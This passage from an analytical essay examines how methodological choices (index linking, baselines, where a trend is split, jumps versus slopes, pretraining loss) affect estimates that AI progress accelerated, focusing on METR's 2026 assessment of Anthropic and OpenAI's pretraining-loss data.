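Elicitation is another possible shared cause, because newer models can benefit from larger budgets on both measures. The trend on AISI's cybersecurity tasks was about 60% steeper at the larger of two token limits, so growing budgets could bend both trends upward.

Their agreement makes it unlikely that a mistake in one dataset produced the acceleration. It is much weaker evidence about progress under a fixed setup or outside programming and mathematics. A more independent check would be to run models from before and after 2024 on one set of tasks with similar discrimination, at the same budgets. WeirdML comes fairly close but has too few early results.

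### Anthropic's index in November 2026

The same choices affected a more recent estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used internal data to examine how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

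METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end is well below the confidence interval, so an interval for one method understates the uncertainty.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

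#### How the index connects to public data

Anthropic built the AECI by copying Epoch's method and adding its own benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect these benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic revised its wording the day after publishing the card to distinguish the two indices.

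A thin link can distort a ratio of slopes as well as individual scores. Suppose the early part of the trend relied mainly on public benchmarks and the later part on internal ones. If the link made each internal unit 20% too large, a true ratio of 1.6 would come out as 1.9. Outsiders can't check for this because they don't have the internal results. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview in April, which makes its score less certain. METR warns that the benchmarks are becoming more saturated.

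Anthropic had done a similar calculation for that card, splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. *Overview*, from the same online summary, gives ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic made the split. The newest model sits at the end of the later segment, so if that segment is short, one high score can raise its slope a lot.

#### Whose past is the baseline?

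When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also names overfitting to benchmarks and Anthropic's comparatively slow past growth as possible reasons why its estimate is too high.

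The ratio of the current pace to the past pace depends as much on the past pace as on the current one. If scores now rise by 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 means that they used to rise by about 15. If they had risen by 21, the ratio would be 1.4 at the same current pace.

Nostalgebraist's account would explain part of the gap. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so its OpenAI data mostly comes from after OpenAI's models had begun improving faster. Including those models raises the baseline and lowers the ratio. On this account, Anthropic's acceleration might be the same change that reasoning training had brought to OpenAI more than a year earlier. METR instead guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain. The benchmark trend doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Anthropic redacted most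 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

#### A jump or a steeper line

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different models and trend lines. Without the smaller Sonnet models, the points fit a large jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the slope instead changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, the ratio is 1.69.

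A one-time jump in scores can easily look like a faster trend. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, except for a 5-point jump halfway through one year. A single straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year has a slope of 22.5 points a year, which is 1.5 times the true rate before and after the jump.

The two descriptions lead to different forecasts. If scores had been rising by 15 points a year, a jump that leaves the slope unchanged implies a gain of 15 points over the next year. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep implies a gain of about 24 points, and a slope 1.9 times as steep with no jump implies about 28.

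The view that the trend has not changed lastingly is the hardest to defend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public models alone could support this view, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Including recent unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models are the most useful data for distinguishing a jump from a steeper slope, but outsiders can't test them.

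Dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit the data and thinks the current pace may well be double the old one, but suspects it was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. Without the Mythos models, the trend rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. If both trends continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, so at least one of these rates is probably temporary. The smaller models may be catching up by training on outputs from Mythos.

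These differences could affect how Anthropic applies its safety policy. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### A measure without elicitation

Measuring pretraining loss requires no prompts, scaffolds or repeated attempts. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the training that turns it into an assistant. In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample from its own codebase.

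*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Measured by loss, the acceleration therefore came almost two years later than it did on the ECI, and was much larger.

Pretraining loss and capability scores can each miss changes that the other captures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't include the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If reinforcement learning caused most of the 2024 acceleration, loss would hardly show it.

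The break in 2026 could also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. As with Anthropic's data, it is unclear whether the break is a one-time jump or a lasting change in slope, and here there are even fewer models after the break. A sevenfold change in how fast the loss falls also doesn't mean that useful abilities are growing seven times as fast.

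### What changes and what stays

| Method choice | Metric | Conclusion under each option |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of ability | Any IRT scale | Steady growth in logits becomes acceleration on an exponential scale and slowing on a logarithmic one |
| First year of data | Ho and colleagues' scale | 0.55 units a year from 2023; 0.42 with earlier years included |
| Task suite | METR's time horizon since 2023 | Doubling every 165 days with TH1; every 131 days with TH1.1 |
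| Token limit | AISI's cybersecurity time horizon | About 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million |
| Type of test | Epoch AI's four measures | Acceleration on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics; none detected on WeirdML |
| Selection of releases | The same four measures | Main conclusions unchanged under four selections |
| Developer | ECI | OpenAI's models sped up in 2024; Anthropic's in late 2025 |
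| Place to split the trend | Anthropic's index, April 2026 | Later slope 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one |
| Developers included | Anthropic's index, November 2026 | 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic; 1.4 for all developers |
| Shape of the trend | Anthropic's index, November 2026 | 1.9 times as fast, or a jump and then 1.63 times |
| Stage of training | OpenAI's pretraining loss, compared with the ECI | Break in February 2026 by loss; in 2024 by the ECI |

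Some findings hold under most of these choices. Models have improved quickly since 2023 on every measure here, and changing the suite or starting year alters the rate but does not eliminate the growth. Progress in programming and mathematics also fairly clearly accelerated around 2024 when measured in logits or doublings of time. The acceleration appears on three of Epoch's measures and under all four selections of releases. It is reasonable to say that the rate of improvement increased by a factor of about two, although changes in tasks and larger budgets may have contributed to the increase.

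Anthropic's more recent acceleration is less certain. Every ratio METR reports is above 1, but 1.1 would be barely noticeable and 2.9 would be enormous. It is also unclear from the data how much of the change was a one-time jump. Estimates of what caused the acceleration are even less certain, because they depend on its size and on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

The benchmark trends also don't establish how fast AI is improving at ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than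 the extrapolation predicted. Four months is a short period, and messy internal work is harder to score than a benchmark, but this comparison is more direct evidence of how fast AI is becoming useful than another refit of the same test scores would be.
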